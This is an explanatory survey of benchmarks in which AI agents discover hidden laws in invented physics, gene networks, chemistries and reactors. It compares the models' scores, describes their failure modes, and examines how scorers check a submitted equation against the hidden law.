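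The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra design harder rooms based on mistakes it had made and corrected in earlier runs. One new room combined the laws of rooms 14 and 15. Another stopped the northward force whenever the blue ball was inside a grey square. In the third, the red and blue balls repelled each other, with the same 10-second pause after a push or throw. GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in two thirds of its runs in room 14 and a third in room 15, but in none of the new rooms. It typically found part of the law and missed a condition, such as the effect of the blue ball's position. The exact rates are unreliable because there were only about three runs in each room.

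### How much the evidence rule matters

Each of the 12 models had 42 runs in altered rooms. Of the 504 reports, 25 stated the law correctly, and 7 of those also passed the evidence check. Without the check, the overall discovery rate would rise from 1.4% to 5%. Claude Opus 5 scored zero because of the check, but most low scores come from reports with a wrong or incomplete law.

The evidence check applies to the whole report, which limits what it shows about individual laws. A report with a correct, well-tested law fails if it also makes an unsupported claim about something else. Suppose that 90% of a model's claims are sound and that errors are independent. A report with 5 claims would pass 59% of the time, and one with 20 claims would pass 12% of the time. Claude Opus 5 explored for more than twice as many turns as GPT-6 Astra, so it may have made more claims. Opus's score of zero on the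 check doesn't prove that its correct laws were guesses.

The choice of judge may also affect the evidence scores. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is an OpenAI model, and the two OpenAI models in the test have the highest evidence scores. They may have presented better evidence, or the judge may give higher scores to a familiar style of reporting. The study used no human graders, whose scores could have helped to settle the question.

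The check for a correct law is strict too, with no credit for partial answers. In room 2, one report correctly described an attraction between the tested red balls, but failed because it didn't establish how the force changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls. A graded score like the one in SciLaws-Parallel would separate reports like this from those with no findings.

### Noticing that something is odd

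In two runs in room 15, the models responded differently when the red ball began to move on its own. GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned collision test, measured the delay and worked out that any push or throw paused the force. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement and carried on with its plan.

To find out how much the missing instruction mattered, the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room. Its discoveries rose from 7 to 12 in 42 runs, and it used fewer turns. The clue probably helped too, and some of the difference could be chance. Even with this help, it failed in 30 runs, so noticing the anomaly was only part of its difficulty.

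The other models didn't take this test, and some may have needed the instruction more. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, stopped after 11 turns on average. An agent told only to explore freely can reasonably stop once it has looked around, so LongChang measures a model's inclination to investigate as well as its ability. A larger budget didn't change this inclination in GPT-6 Astra, which still stopped after about 40 turns when allowed 500 and made no more discoveries.

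A model that is told to find a law still has to notice anomalies. In one run in the dark-matter world of *DiscoverPhysics*, Claude Opus 4.7 had been told that the physics might be unfamiliar. It measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, but attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion.

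## Invented organisms and gene networks

A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that turn one another up or down. Their combined activity shapes an organism's visible traits. In LUCA and ActiveSciBench-GRN, the hidden law is such a network, and an agent investigates it by disturbing genes and measuring the effects.

### How LUCA builds an organism

Gogleva and colleagues at the biotechnology company Relation Therapeutics generate each organism with a program. The standard organism has 20 genes in four modules, with many connections within each module and few between modules. Three external signals can also act on the genes. The genes determine three traits, and the program adjusts each trait to 0.5 in a healthy organism.

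Every gene has an activity between 0 and 1. The simulator repeats this update until the activities settle:

sᵢ ← σ(β(Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ + cᵢ + bᵢ)) + εᵢ, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here sᵢ is the activity of gene i, and wᵢⱼ is the effect of gene j on gene i, positive if j activates i and negative if it inhibits i. cᵢ is the input from active signals, bᵢ is the gene's own bias, and εᵢ is random noise. The function σ maps any total to between 0 and 1, and β controls how abruptly genes switch. The table shows how the three difficulty tiers differ.

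| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of connections between genes | 34 | 67 | 102 |
| Share of inhibiting connections | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Steepness β | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Genes that act directly on a trait | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Hidden genes | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An agent can block a gene (set its activity to zero), boost it to the maximum, dampen it or activate a signal. Each experiment returns the three traits but not the genes' activity. In the hard tier, a quarter of the genes are hidden. The agent can't disturb them, but they still influence the others.

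After its experiments, the agent predicts the traits for two pairs of interventions it hasn't tried together. The effects of the two genes aren't additive, so the agent can't get the answer by summing two earlier results.

LUCA also has a disease mode, in which the program locks one gene fully on or off, or leaves one signal permanently active. This pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent has to name the fault and then find an intervention that restores the trait. It must commit to a diagnosis before testing any such intervention, because otherwise it could try them until one worked and infer the fault from that.

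### A successful rescue with the wrong diagnosis

A network of three genes is enough to show how an agent can cure an organism without understanding it. Suppose gene A inhibits gene B, gene B activates gene C, and the trait equals the activity of C. With β = 1 and no noise or signals, let

A = σ(2), B = σ(2 − 4A), C = σ(2B − 0.3).

The fault is that A is locked off.

| | A | B | C (the trait) |
|---|---|---|---|
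| Healthy organism | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| A locked off | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| A locked off, agent blocks B | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

If the healthy range is 0.4 to 0.6, the sick organism's trait is too high. The agent finds that blocking B lowers the trait and concludes that B is locked on. Its rescue works because it brings the trait to 0.43, which is in the healthy range, but its diagnosis is wrong. B was overactive only because A had stopped suppressing it.

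Boosting A would distinguish the two explanations. If B is locked on, no change to A would affect the trait, which would stay at about 0.85. If A is locked off and the boost overrides the lock, B would fall to 0.12 and the trait to 0.48.

Claude Opus 4.6 made a mistake of this kind in a session that Gogleva and colleagues published. It blocked genes in groups of five to narrow down the fault, then tested them one at a time. After 21 experiments, it reported that gene G012 was locked on. Blocking G012 brought every trait back to its healthy range, but the real fault was that G018 was locked off.

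### Scores for seven models

The researchers tested seven models on 20 organisms in each tier. The table shows results for the medium tier in disease mode. A diagnosis scores 1 if it identifies the right gene or signal and the right type of fault, and 0.5 if only the type is wrong. The rescue score is the share of abnormal traits that the agent restored.

| Model | Share of query budget used | Prediction | Diagnosis | Rescue |
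|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 0.92 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 77% | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 67% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

On average, the models scored 0.71 for rescue and 0.25 for diagnosis. The averages are similar in the other tiers, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better at diagnosis than at rescue on hard organisms.

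Some of the gap could come from ambiguity, because different faults can produce the same abnormal traits. On average, a medium organism has 0.5 alternative faults that would produce the same traits, and a hard one has 1.25. But an easy organism has only 0.05, and the gap is still wide for easy organisms. Qwen 3.5, for example, rescued all of them but scored only 0.30 for diagnosis.

Rescues in the easy tier are weak evidence of skill, however, because a baseline that ran no experiments scored 0.53 for rescue there, compared with 0.20 on medium organisms. An earlier version of the scorer inflated rescue scores by giving two-thirds credit to an intervention that changed nothing when one trait out of three was abnormal. The scores above use the corrected measure, as do those in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*. In a note from November 2026, Gogleva and colleagues warn that further fixes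 may change some of their results.

The agents' failure to run the right experiment explains only part of their poor diagnosis. In eight of the organisms, the fault was a signal that was always on, which can look like a gene that is always on. An agent can check by activating the signal, which should have no effect if it is already on. The agents ran this test in 36 of 56 sessions, but only one of the 56 earned any credit for diagnosis, and that was half credit. A result of "no change" is easy to overlook, which may be why the agents didn't use it.

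### How much evidence the agents collected

On healthy medium organisms, GPT-5.1 tested 87% of the genes and scored 0.78 for prediction, while DeepSeek V3.1 tested 65% and scored 0.93. GPT-4o tested about half and scored 0.67, hardly better than the 0.63 scored by a program that predicts 0.5 for every trait. That program scores that high because most traits barely change in any one prediction task.

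The contrast is greater in larger organisms. With 640 genes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disturbed 526 of them and DeepSeek V3.1 disturbed 16, yet they scored 0.93 and 0.92. Gogleva and colleagues treat this as a difference in strategy, but disturbing 16 genes is unlikely to reveal how a network of 640 works. Agents are instructed to save part of the budget for the prediction tasks, so DeepSeek may have waited to see which genes a task involved and then tested those. That would be an efficient way to answer the question without needing a model of the whole organism.

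### When the answer is a graph

In ActiveSciBench-GRN, the agent has to give the gene network as its answer, which LUCA's main scores don't require. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark along with a set of enzyme tasks and a method for solving both.

Each task has five nodes: a signal S, genes A, B and C, and a regulator R, which may be irrelevant. In each experiment, the agent turns chosen nodes up or down and sees how expression changes in the nodes downstream. It gets 20 experiments in the main comparison. After experimenting, the agent submits a directed graph in which each link either activates or represses its target.

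Indirect effects make the hidden graph difficult to infer. In one task, the graph is the chain S → A → B → C. Raising A also raises C, so an agent may wrongly add a direct link from A to C. If the agent raises A while holding B down and C doesn't respond, the effect must pass through B.

The scorer compares the submitted links with the true ones. Precision is the share of submitted links that are correct, recall is the share of true links that the agent found, and the F1 score combines them:

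F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

An agent that submits the correct chain plus a false link from A to C has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.86. It scores 0 on exact recovery, which requires every link to be right. A separate score measures whether the agent distinguished activation from repression.

| Method | Edge F1 | Sign accuracy | Exact graph |
|---|---|---|---|
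| NOTEARS | 27.6% | 58.2% | 2.2% |
| Random experiments | 35.6% | 84.4% | 2.2% |
| GENIE3 | 38.6% | 79.1% | 0% |
| Experiments chosen by uncertainty | 50.1% | 88.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4% | 79.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with code | 54.7% | 86.0% | 0% |
| GIES | 56.3% | 85.8% | 6.7% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 72.5% | 98.2% | 31.1% |

NOTEARS, GENIE3 and GIES are conventional programs that infer a graph from a fixed set of data. LLM-AutoSciLab also uses GPT-4o-mini but, like EvoSCM, chooses experiments that distinguish between its rival hypotheses. It recovered 14 of the 45 graphs exactly. GPT-4o-mini alone found about as many links as most of the other methods but never got a whole graph right. In the chain task, for instance, it added links that skipped steps. Its scores are weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would perform, and Kabra and colleagues didn't test those models.

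Gogleva and colleagues also compared the links between genes and traits found in LUCA sessions with the true ones. On medium organisms, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 score of the seven models, 0.75, but its predictions tended to be slightly worse on the organisms where its F1 was higher. On hard organisms, its sessions produced an average of 34 links, while the true number was only about 12. The researchers inferred a link whenever disturbing one gene shifted a trait by more than 0.05, so many of the extra links were probably indirect effects.

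### Real systems with the reactions removed

*Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents SciGym, a benchmark based on real systems rather than invented ones. It uses 350 published models of processes such as cell signalling and metabolism from BioModels, a public repository. The researchers delete all the reactions from a model and replace its identifiers with random four-character strings. The agent changes the starting concentrations, sees how every substance changes over time, and has to work out the deleted reactions.

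A simple example is an enzyme reaction:

E + S ⇌ ES → E + P

The enzyme E binds the substrate S to form a complex ES, which releases the product P and the unchanged enzyme. SciGym checks whether the agent found the right reactants and products, and separately whether its model reproduces the concentrations. It doesn't check the formula for the speed of each reaction.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of six models on the 137 smaller systems. Its F1 score was 0.34 for matching reactions and 0.18 when it also had to identify modifiers, which change a reaction's speed without being used up. An agent can't identify a modifier from its concentration alone, so it has to vary that concentration and watch the rate of a reaction between other substances. GPT-4.1 found none of the links that involved modifiers. The models that the agents built of these systems also became less accurate when the starting concentrations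 changed, a sign that they were partly fitted to the experiments the agents had run.

### Alien genetics and artificial food webs

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has three environments, including the Alien Genetics Laboratory, where an agent crosses organisms to discover hidden rules of inheritance. The organisms carry three copies of each gene, and their reproductive cells carry one or two. The agent has to describe how the organisms inherit traits and which gene combinations are lethal.

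Ordinary genetics gives the wrong expectations for an invented organism with three copies of a gene. On Earth, when two parents each have one dominant copy A and one recessive copy a, a quarter of their offspring get two recessive copies. Suppose two alien parents are both AAa, and each offspring gets one copy from one parent and two from the other. Each parent has only one a to pass on, so no offspring can be aaa, and a trait that needs three recessive copies would never appear among them.

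An LLM judge grades the agent's written account point by point. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of five models when every agent had to run 25 experiments. GLM-4.5 did best with a limit of 25 experiments and worse with higher limits. Luo and colleagues found that human participants outscored the models across the benchmark, but all five models date from 2025 or earlier.

Tasks built on invented ecologies usually require less explanation. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes Ecosphere, a game in which an agent stocks a sealed habitat and the simulator runs it for 30 days. The agent has to learn which species eat what, which compete, and how waste builds up, but it earns points for a successful habitat, not for describing the food web. Over five attempts, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness averaged a best score of 80.1, close to the top human's 85.0. The species include snails, shrimp and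 algae, so ordinary knowledge can help. LSR-Synth's population-equation tasks do require the law itself.

### What renaming hides

New names are useful in SciGym because the answers are in a public repository, and a model that saw a familiar protein name might remember the published reactions. Without the names, a model can still recognise a pattern, such as a substrate that falls while a product rises and a third substance rises and then falls. But every model did better with experiments than without them, so the renamed file alone didn't give them all the information they needed.

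The test of real gene names in LUCA found no effect, even when the instructions invited the agent to use its knowledge of biology, but the test covered only two models and only healthy organisms.

Gogleva and colleagues also tested whether agents rely on more general expectations about gene networks. They reversed every sign in an organism, so that activation became inhibition and inhibition became activation. Prediction scores didn't change significantly for six of the seven models, and GPT-4o did better on the reversed organisms. With only 20 organisms, the test could have missed differences of up to about 0.15. It also left out diagnosis, where the models were weakest.

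Familiar structure is a bigger concern in ActiveSciBench-GRN. Its 45 tasks use only five motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in real gene networks, such as the activation chain and the toggle switch, in which two genes repress each other. Each motif has three versions, so by that description there are only 15 different graphs, with different strengths and response curves at each difficulty level. An agent that knows the standard motifs could choose among a few candidates, whatever the genes are called. Kabra and colleagues argue that agents can't succeed by retrieving a known answer, but they base this on the number of possible graphs rather than the number the tasks use. Five nodes have 20 possible links, and each can be absent, activating or repressing, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, graphs.

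## Invented chemistries and reaction rules

The designer of an artificial chemistry must specify a set of substances, a rule for what they form when combined, and a limit on the number of experiments. The substances can be almost anything, such as coloured potions or strings of letters. The agent has to find the rule by combining them. ActiveSciBench-Chem, the enzyme half of Kabra and colleagues' benchmark, has the same structure but takes its hidden laws from real biochemistry.

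### Potions and stones

*Alchemy* (2021) describes a 3D game for testing meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In each trial, the agent has 60 seconds, three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. It uses the potions to turn the stones into more valuable ones, then drops them in the cauldron to collect points. A hidden structure, the "chemistry", determines what each colour of potion does and how much each kind of stone is worth. The chemistry stays the same for the ten trials of an episode, and then the program draws a new one.

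Suppose a red potion turns small stones into large ones in one episode. An agent that discovers this in the first trial can use it in the other nine, although the stones and potions will be different. The red potion may do something else in the next episode, so an agent benefits from knowing how the program builds chemistries but not from remembering old ones. According to *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the constraints on a chemistry let an agent quickly rule out many possible potion effects. That study used a symbolic version of the game with 20 steps per trial, which gave an agent 200 steps per episode to both experiment and earn points.

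*Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) turned Alchemy into a text game for language models. In most of its experiments, the researchers cleared the model's context after each episode, so it started each new chemistry without notes on the last one. An agent in Alchemy never has to state the chemistry, and its score measures only how well it used what it had learned.

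### A reactor for strings of letters

*IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 300 handmade puzzles, 100 of which take place in a "reactor". The substances are strings of letters, such as A or CAB, and the agent's goal is to make a target string. It puts two strings into the reactor, sees what comes out and can use the product in later reactions. All letters behave alike, and each puzzle follows one of four reaction rules.

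| Rule | A + B | AB + C | AB + CDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the strings in order | AB | ABC | ABCDE |
| Join them in reverse order | BA | CAB | CDEAB |
| Insert the shorter string into the middle of the longer one | AB | ACB | CDABE |
| Attach the shorter string to the start of the longer one and split off the rest | AB | AC and B | CAB and DE |

The fourth rule joins AB and CD in order as a special case, and the table is based on the assumption that the rule also joins single letters in order.

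If an agent tries A + B and gets AB, it can rule out the reverse order, but the other three rules still fit. AB + C is a good next experiment because each rule gives a different product. AA + A would be useless, since all four rules give AAA. AB + CD would be only partly useful, because the first and fourth rules both give ABCD.

The agent doesn't have this list of rules, so it also has to think of possible rules itself. If AB + C gives ACB, the reactor could be inserting the shorter string in the middle of the longer one or after its first letter. Adding E to ABCD would show which, because the first rule gives ABECD and the second gives AEBCD.

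None of the four rules creates or destroys letters, much as real reactions conserve atoms, so the agent can tell which letters a target needs. It still has to plan the order of the reactions. To make CAB from single letters under the insertion rule, for example, it can combine C and B to get CB, then insert A. He and colleagues also tested agents that already knew the rule, to see how much of the difficulty lay in applying it.

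The IDEA agent writes down a hypothesis and a plan and revises them as results come in. Across all three types of puzzle, this approach raised success rates by roughly 10% compared with a ReAct agent and reduced repeated actions by 30.2%. The agents still did worse than the 50 human participants. The agents explored inefficiently and were reluctant to give up their first hypothesis when the evidence contradicted it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

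### Enzymes with a hidden rate law

Each of the 57 tasks in ActiveSciBench-Chem simulates an enzyme that turns a substrate into a product, and the agent has to find a formula for the reaction rate. The agent sets seven conditions: the concentrations of the substrate, a second substrate, an inhibitor and the product, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the pH. The simulator returns the initial reaction rate and some related measurements. Each formula depends on only some of the seven conditions, and the agent has to work out which ones.

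The simplest law is the Michaelis–Menten equation,

rate = kES/(K + S),

where E is the amount of enzyme, S is the substrate concentration, and k and K are constants. The rate rises with S and then levels off as the enzyme becomes fully occupied.

An inhibitor with concentration I can slow the reaction in different ways:

competitive: rate = kES/(K(1 + I/Kᵢ) + S)

noncompetitive: rate = kES/((K + S)(1 + I/Kᵢ))

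When kE, K, Kᵢ and I all equal 1 and S is 0.1, the competitive law gives a rate of 0.048 and the noncompetitive law gives 0.045, so an agent could easily confuse them. When S is 10, the rates are 0.83 and 0.45, because a large amount of substrate overcomes a competitive inhibitor but not a noncompetitive one.

LLM-AutoSciLab searches for conditions like these. A small language model generates many candidate laws, a larger model suggests where to look for differences between them, and a symbolic regression program refines the formulas as results come in.

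Unlike the reaction rates in LSR-Synth, these laws have no made-up terms. They come from nine standard families, combinations of these, and less common types of enzyme behaviour. Kabra and colleagues kept the real variable names to test scientific reasoning rather than the matching of anonymous symbols. As with the gene networks, they argue that agents can't rely on retrieval because there are too many possibilities, here more than 6 × 10¹⁶ settings of the hidden constants. But symbolic accuracy ignores the constants, so this number is a poor measure of how easily an agent could guess the form of a law, and an agent that knows enzyme kinetics can start from a fairly short list of candidate forms.

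### Two methods for finding the rate law

The table shows symbolic accuracy in the original tests. Both LLM-AutoSciLab and the agents in the first row use GPT-4o-mini as their main model.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with or without code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian optimization | 22.2% | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| PySR | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Bayesian experimental design | 77.8% | 19.2% | 0% | 31.6% |
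| LLM-AutoSciLab | 55.6% | 22.2% | 42.9% | 35.1% |

GPT-4o-mini alone tended to submit a generic textbook formula without testing which variables mattered, so knowing the standard laws wasn't enough. Bayesian experimental design also chooses experiments that distinguish between rival laws, but those laws come from a fixed list, which could explain why it failed on the hard tasks.

The overall figures probably make LLM-AutoSciLab look better than it is. Its percentages are consistent with a test on all 57 tasks, 21 of them hard, but those for Bayesian experimental design are consistent with only 38 tasks, three of them hard. If those counts are right, LLM-AutoSciLab solved 11 of 36 easy and medium tasks and Bayesian design solved 12 of 35. LLM-AutoSciLab's whole lead would then come from the nine hard tasks it solved, and Bayesian design would have attempted only three hard tasks. LLM-AutoSciLab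 could also keep a formula from earlier in a run if it scored clearly better against the hidden law, a comparison that a scientist studying a real enzyme couldn't make.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) tested a different method on the same tasks. The system keeps a pool of formulas and gives more weight to those that fit the data well with few constants. It then runs the experiment for which the weighted formulas' predictions differ most. A language model helps fill the pool at the start and proposes six more formulas if the best one fits poorly, but the program does the fitting and chooses the experiments.

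A run passes if its formula predicts one plus the rate under new conditions with a typical error of less than about 5%. After 25 experiments, Model Discovery Agent passed 78.4% of runs and LLM-AutoSciLab passed 15.8%. Both used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna. A program that could solve only the nine standard laws would also score 15.8% (9/57).

Model Discovery Agent had a head start because its pool begins with those nine laws. But when Murphy restricted it to them, its pass rate after 15 experiments was 33 points lower overall and 40 points lower on the other 48 tasks, so much of its success depended on the language model's proposals. Choosing experiments also helped. On a sample of twelve tasks, the squared prediction error was about a third as large with chosen experiments as with random ones.

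LLM-AutoSciLab was at a disadvantage with only ten experiments; its makers gave it 60 in their own main comparison. It often chose overfitted formulas that used all seven variables, because it compared some formulas' training scores with others' validation scores. Murphy corrected this, which reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

The two papers' scores aren't comparable, because a formula can pass Murphy's test without having the right form. In one task, the rate was proportional to a power of the substrate concentration. After 15 experiments, LLM-AutoSciLab submitted a product of powers of all seven variables, most with exponents near zero, and passed. Model Discovery Agent submitted a formula that levels off at high concentrations and failed. In another task, it found the true law but multiplied it by three unnecessary factors, and still passed.

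### An alien market and a reactor with fictional chemicals

In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) asked agents only to describe the rules of an unfamiliar system. In their first test, aliens run a market but won't sell anything whose name contains the letter m or p. The agent names items one at a time and learns whether it can buy each one.

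GPT-5 did best of five models when the agents decided when to stop, but it also ran many more experiments. The others improved markedly when the researchers required a set number of experiments, from 5 to 90, so their earlier failures were at least partly due to stopping too soon.

The first item tested often influenced the result. Agents commonly began with "apple", and some concluded that the aliens reject words with a double p, then ran further tests that seemed to confirm it. Testing "pear" would have exposed the mistake, because the word has only one p and no m.

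Some rules are also much harder to notice than others. In a list of 10,000 English words, about 32% contain m or p, so an agent choosing words at random would be refused on about a third of its tries. Only 1.3% contain z, so if the aliens objected to z instead, an agent that tried 20 random words would have a 77% chance of seeing no refusals.

The second test simulates a reactor for atomic layer deposition, a method that chipmakers use to build up very thin films. The simplest version has two fictional chemicals, A and B:

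sA + B → sB + S + E

sB + A → sA + E

Here sA and sB are surfaces covered with A or B, S is the solid film and E is a waste gas. Once B has reacted with the whole surface, adding more B does nothing until A restores the surface. A full cycle therefore adds a fixed amount of solid. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro controlled the valves, gas flow and temperatures. It could see only the pressure and the mass of the film, and had 3,600 seconds of simulated reactor time.

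The agent discovered the cycle in all three runs when the reactions were fast. The researchers then slowed the second reaction and made B less volatile, so an expert would have had to heat B's container from 300 to 550 kelvin and keep its valve open for at least 40 seconds. The agent never did this, even with twice as much time. It found a process with very low growth and studied that instead.

Werbrouck and colleagues then told the agent roughly how much a single layer should weigh. In one of three runs, it found the slow reaction and completed it. In another, it increased growth by heating the reactor until B decomposed, but mistook this for the layer-by-layer process. The third run made no progress. The hint gave the agent a reason to think the growth was too low, but three runs are too few to measure how much it helped.

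When the system had four chemicals, different parts of it were discovered in different runs. In one run, the agent discovered how to deposit a film and how to block its growth with chemical D. It used A to clean the surface but didn't recognise that A and C could remove the film one layer at a time. In another run, the agent found this removal process but missed the deposition cycle.

Werbrouck and colleagues count these results as discovery because they made up the rules themselves. The market's rules are clearly invented, but the reactor's four chemicals are based on hydrogen fluoride, water, trimethylaluminium (a common ingredient in film deposition) and ethanol. The agent saw only the letters A to D, but a model that knows about atomic layer deposition could still guess that the reactions stop when the surface is full. It couldn't know in advance which letters would react or how long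 the reactions would take.

### Simulators of real compounds

Other simulated laboratories test whether a model can combine experiments with knowledge of real chemistry. In *ChemDeduce* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the model has to identify a sample, which is one of 200 real chemicals. It doesn't get the list, so it has to supply the candidates from memory. It learns what the sample looks like, requests tests in ordinary language and names the substance when it is ready. If a white powder fizzes in acid, for example, a model that knows chemistry will suspect a carbonate. Eight models identified between 23.8% and 67.3% of the samples.

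*Crucible* (2026) covers a wider range of chemical research, with 12 families of tasks in areas such as molecular design, synthesis planning and analysis. Recall is a legitimate part of the work in both benchmarks. A model may give a wrong answer in ChemDeduce because it chose a poor experiment or because it didn't know the compound. The string reactor rules out the second cause.

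## Comparing a submitted equation with the hidden law

An agent in NewtonBench, SciLaws-Parallel or ActiveSciBench-Chem finishes by submitting a formula, and the benchmark scores how close it is to the hidden law. The scorer can compare the numbers that the two formulas produce or the formulas themselves, and these methods often give different results.

Suppose the hidden law is y = r^−1.5 and three agents submit different formulas. The first submits a quadratic, 1 − 1.5(r − 1) + 1.875(r − 1)², which matches the law's value, slope and curvature at r = 1. The second submits 1.2r^−1.5, which has the right exponent but the wrong constant. The third submits r^−2, perhaps copying the exponent from Newton's law of gravitation.

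| r | Hidden law | Quadratic | 1.2r^−1.5 | r^−2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.761 | 0.775 | 0.913 | 0.694 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 1.375 | 0.424 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 5.5 | 0.231 | 0.111 |

The quadratic stays within 2% of the law between r = 1 and r = 1.2. But it reaches its lowest point at r = 1.4 and then rises, while the law keeps falling. At r = 3 the quadratic is almost 29 times the law's value.

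### Errors in the predictions

Shojaee and colleagues use two numerical measures in LLM-SRBench. The first is normalized mean squared error:

NMSE = Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²/Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value at test point i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect formula scores 0, and a formula that always predicts the average scores 1.

The second measure, accuracy within a tolerance τ, is all or nothing. A formula passes if

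max |(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)/yᵢ| ≤ τ,

so with a tolerance of 10%, a single prediction that is off by 11% fails the whole formula.

Logarithmic error measures the ratio between predicted and true values instead of the difference. One version, which Huang and colleagues use for some of their tasks, is the average of |log ŷᵢ − log yᵢ|. Predicting twice the true value gives the same error as predicting half of it.

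The table applies these measures to the three submissions, using natural logarithms.

| Measure | Quadratic | 1.2r^−1.5 | r^−2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error from r = 1 to 1.2 | 1.9% | 20% | 8.7% |
| NMSE at r = 1, 1.1 and 1.2 | 0.007 | 3.2 | 0.21 |
| Largest error from r = 1 to 3 | 2,758% | 20% | 42% |
| NMSE at r = 1, 2 and 3 | 80 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic error at r = 1, 2 and 3 | 1.57 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

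Over the narrow range, the quadratic looks best and the formula with the right form looks worst, failing a 10% tolerance that both wrong formulas pass. A 1% tolerance would reject the quadratic, whose error rises above 1% at about r = 1.16. But a tighter tolerance also makes it harder for an agent with the right form and slightly inaccurate constants to pass.

Over the wider range, the quadratic fails every test. NMSE still ranks r^−2 above 1.2r^−1.5, which has the right form, because NMSE gives the most weight to errors where y is large, and r^−2 is exact at r = 1. Logarithmic error ranks 1.2r^−1.5 first.

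NMSE can be low despite large relative errors when the true values span several orders of magnitude. If the true law is r^−1.5 and an agent submits r^−1.5 + 0.01, the prediction at r = 100 is eleven times too large, but the NMSE over r = 0.01, 1 and 100 is below 10⁻⁹. A formula with enough adjustable constants can also have a low NMSE without being right. In the data-blind test on LLM-SRBench, GPT-3.5-turbo guessed formulas from the problem description, and an optimiser then fitted the constants. The chemistry formulas had an NMSE of 0.0023, but none had the right form.

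A tolerance on relative error is misleading when the true value is close to zero. An oscillator, for example, passes through zero twice in every cycle. If its true position is 0.001 and the formula predicts 0.002, the relative error is 100%, although the difference may be too small to matter. Discarding a few of the worst test points before applying the tolerance would reduce this problem.

Yu and colleagues report root mean squared logarithmic error for NewtonBench and ActiveSciBench-Chem. Logarithms are undefined for zero and negative values, and the usual version of this measure adds 1 to every value before taking the logarithm. This handles zeros but hides errors in small quantities. At r = 100, the hidden law gives 0.001 and a submission of 1/r gives 0.01, which is ten times too large, but ln 1.01 and ln 1.001 differ by only 0.009. One agent in NewtonBench measured a force of 6.674 ×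 10⁻²³, and at that scale the added 1 would hide almost any mistake.

None of these measures can make up for test points that are too close together or too close to the training data. One of Huang and colleagues' real-data tasks concerns the proton form factor, which describes how electric charge is distributed inside a proton. The training data stop at 1.83 on the input scale, and the test data run from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini fitted six kinds of formula, all with nearly the same error on the training data. At the far end of the test range, the six formulas' predictions ranged from 0.088 to 1.02.

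### Comparing the formulas themselves

The simplest way to compare two formulas, checking whether they are identical as text, would reject a correct answer written in another form, such as 1/(r√r) for r^−1.5. Tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one formula's tree of operations into the other's. Changing r^−1.5 to r^−2 takes one edit, while changing it to 1/(r√r) takes several, so the wrong law looks closer than the right one. Shojaee and colleagues reject both methods because they miss this kind of equivalence.

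A computer-algebra program such as SymPy can subtract one formula from the other and simplify the result, which is zero if the formulas are equal. For example, it can simplify r^−1.5 − 1/(r√r) to zero for positive r. Mathematicians have proved that no program can always decide whether two formulas are equal once they include functions such as sines and absolute values. Agents also submit Python functions with loops and branches, which an algebra program may not be able to read.

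Constants cause more trouble in practice. If the hidden law is r^−1.5, an agent working from noisy data might submit 0.998r^−1.503, and subtracting one from the other doesn't give zero. The scorer can replace the constants with placeholders before comparing the formulas. But if it also replaces the exponents, both r^−1.5 and r^−2 become C₁r^C₂, and the wrong law passes. NewtonBench avoids this by requiring the exponents to match exactly.

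Formulas with unnecessary terms can also pass when constants are replaced by placeholders. *SurfaceBench* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of equations for three-dimensional surfaces, used GPT-4o to decide whether any values of the constants would make the submission equal to the hidden equation. Under that rule, an agent could submit C₁r^C₂ + C₃ sin(C₄r) for the law r^−1.5 and pass, because the two are equal when C₁ = 1, C₂ = −1.5 and C₃ = 0. The submission would pass even if the agent had fitted a large value for C₃.

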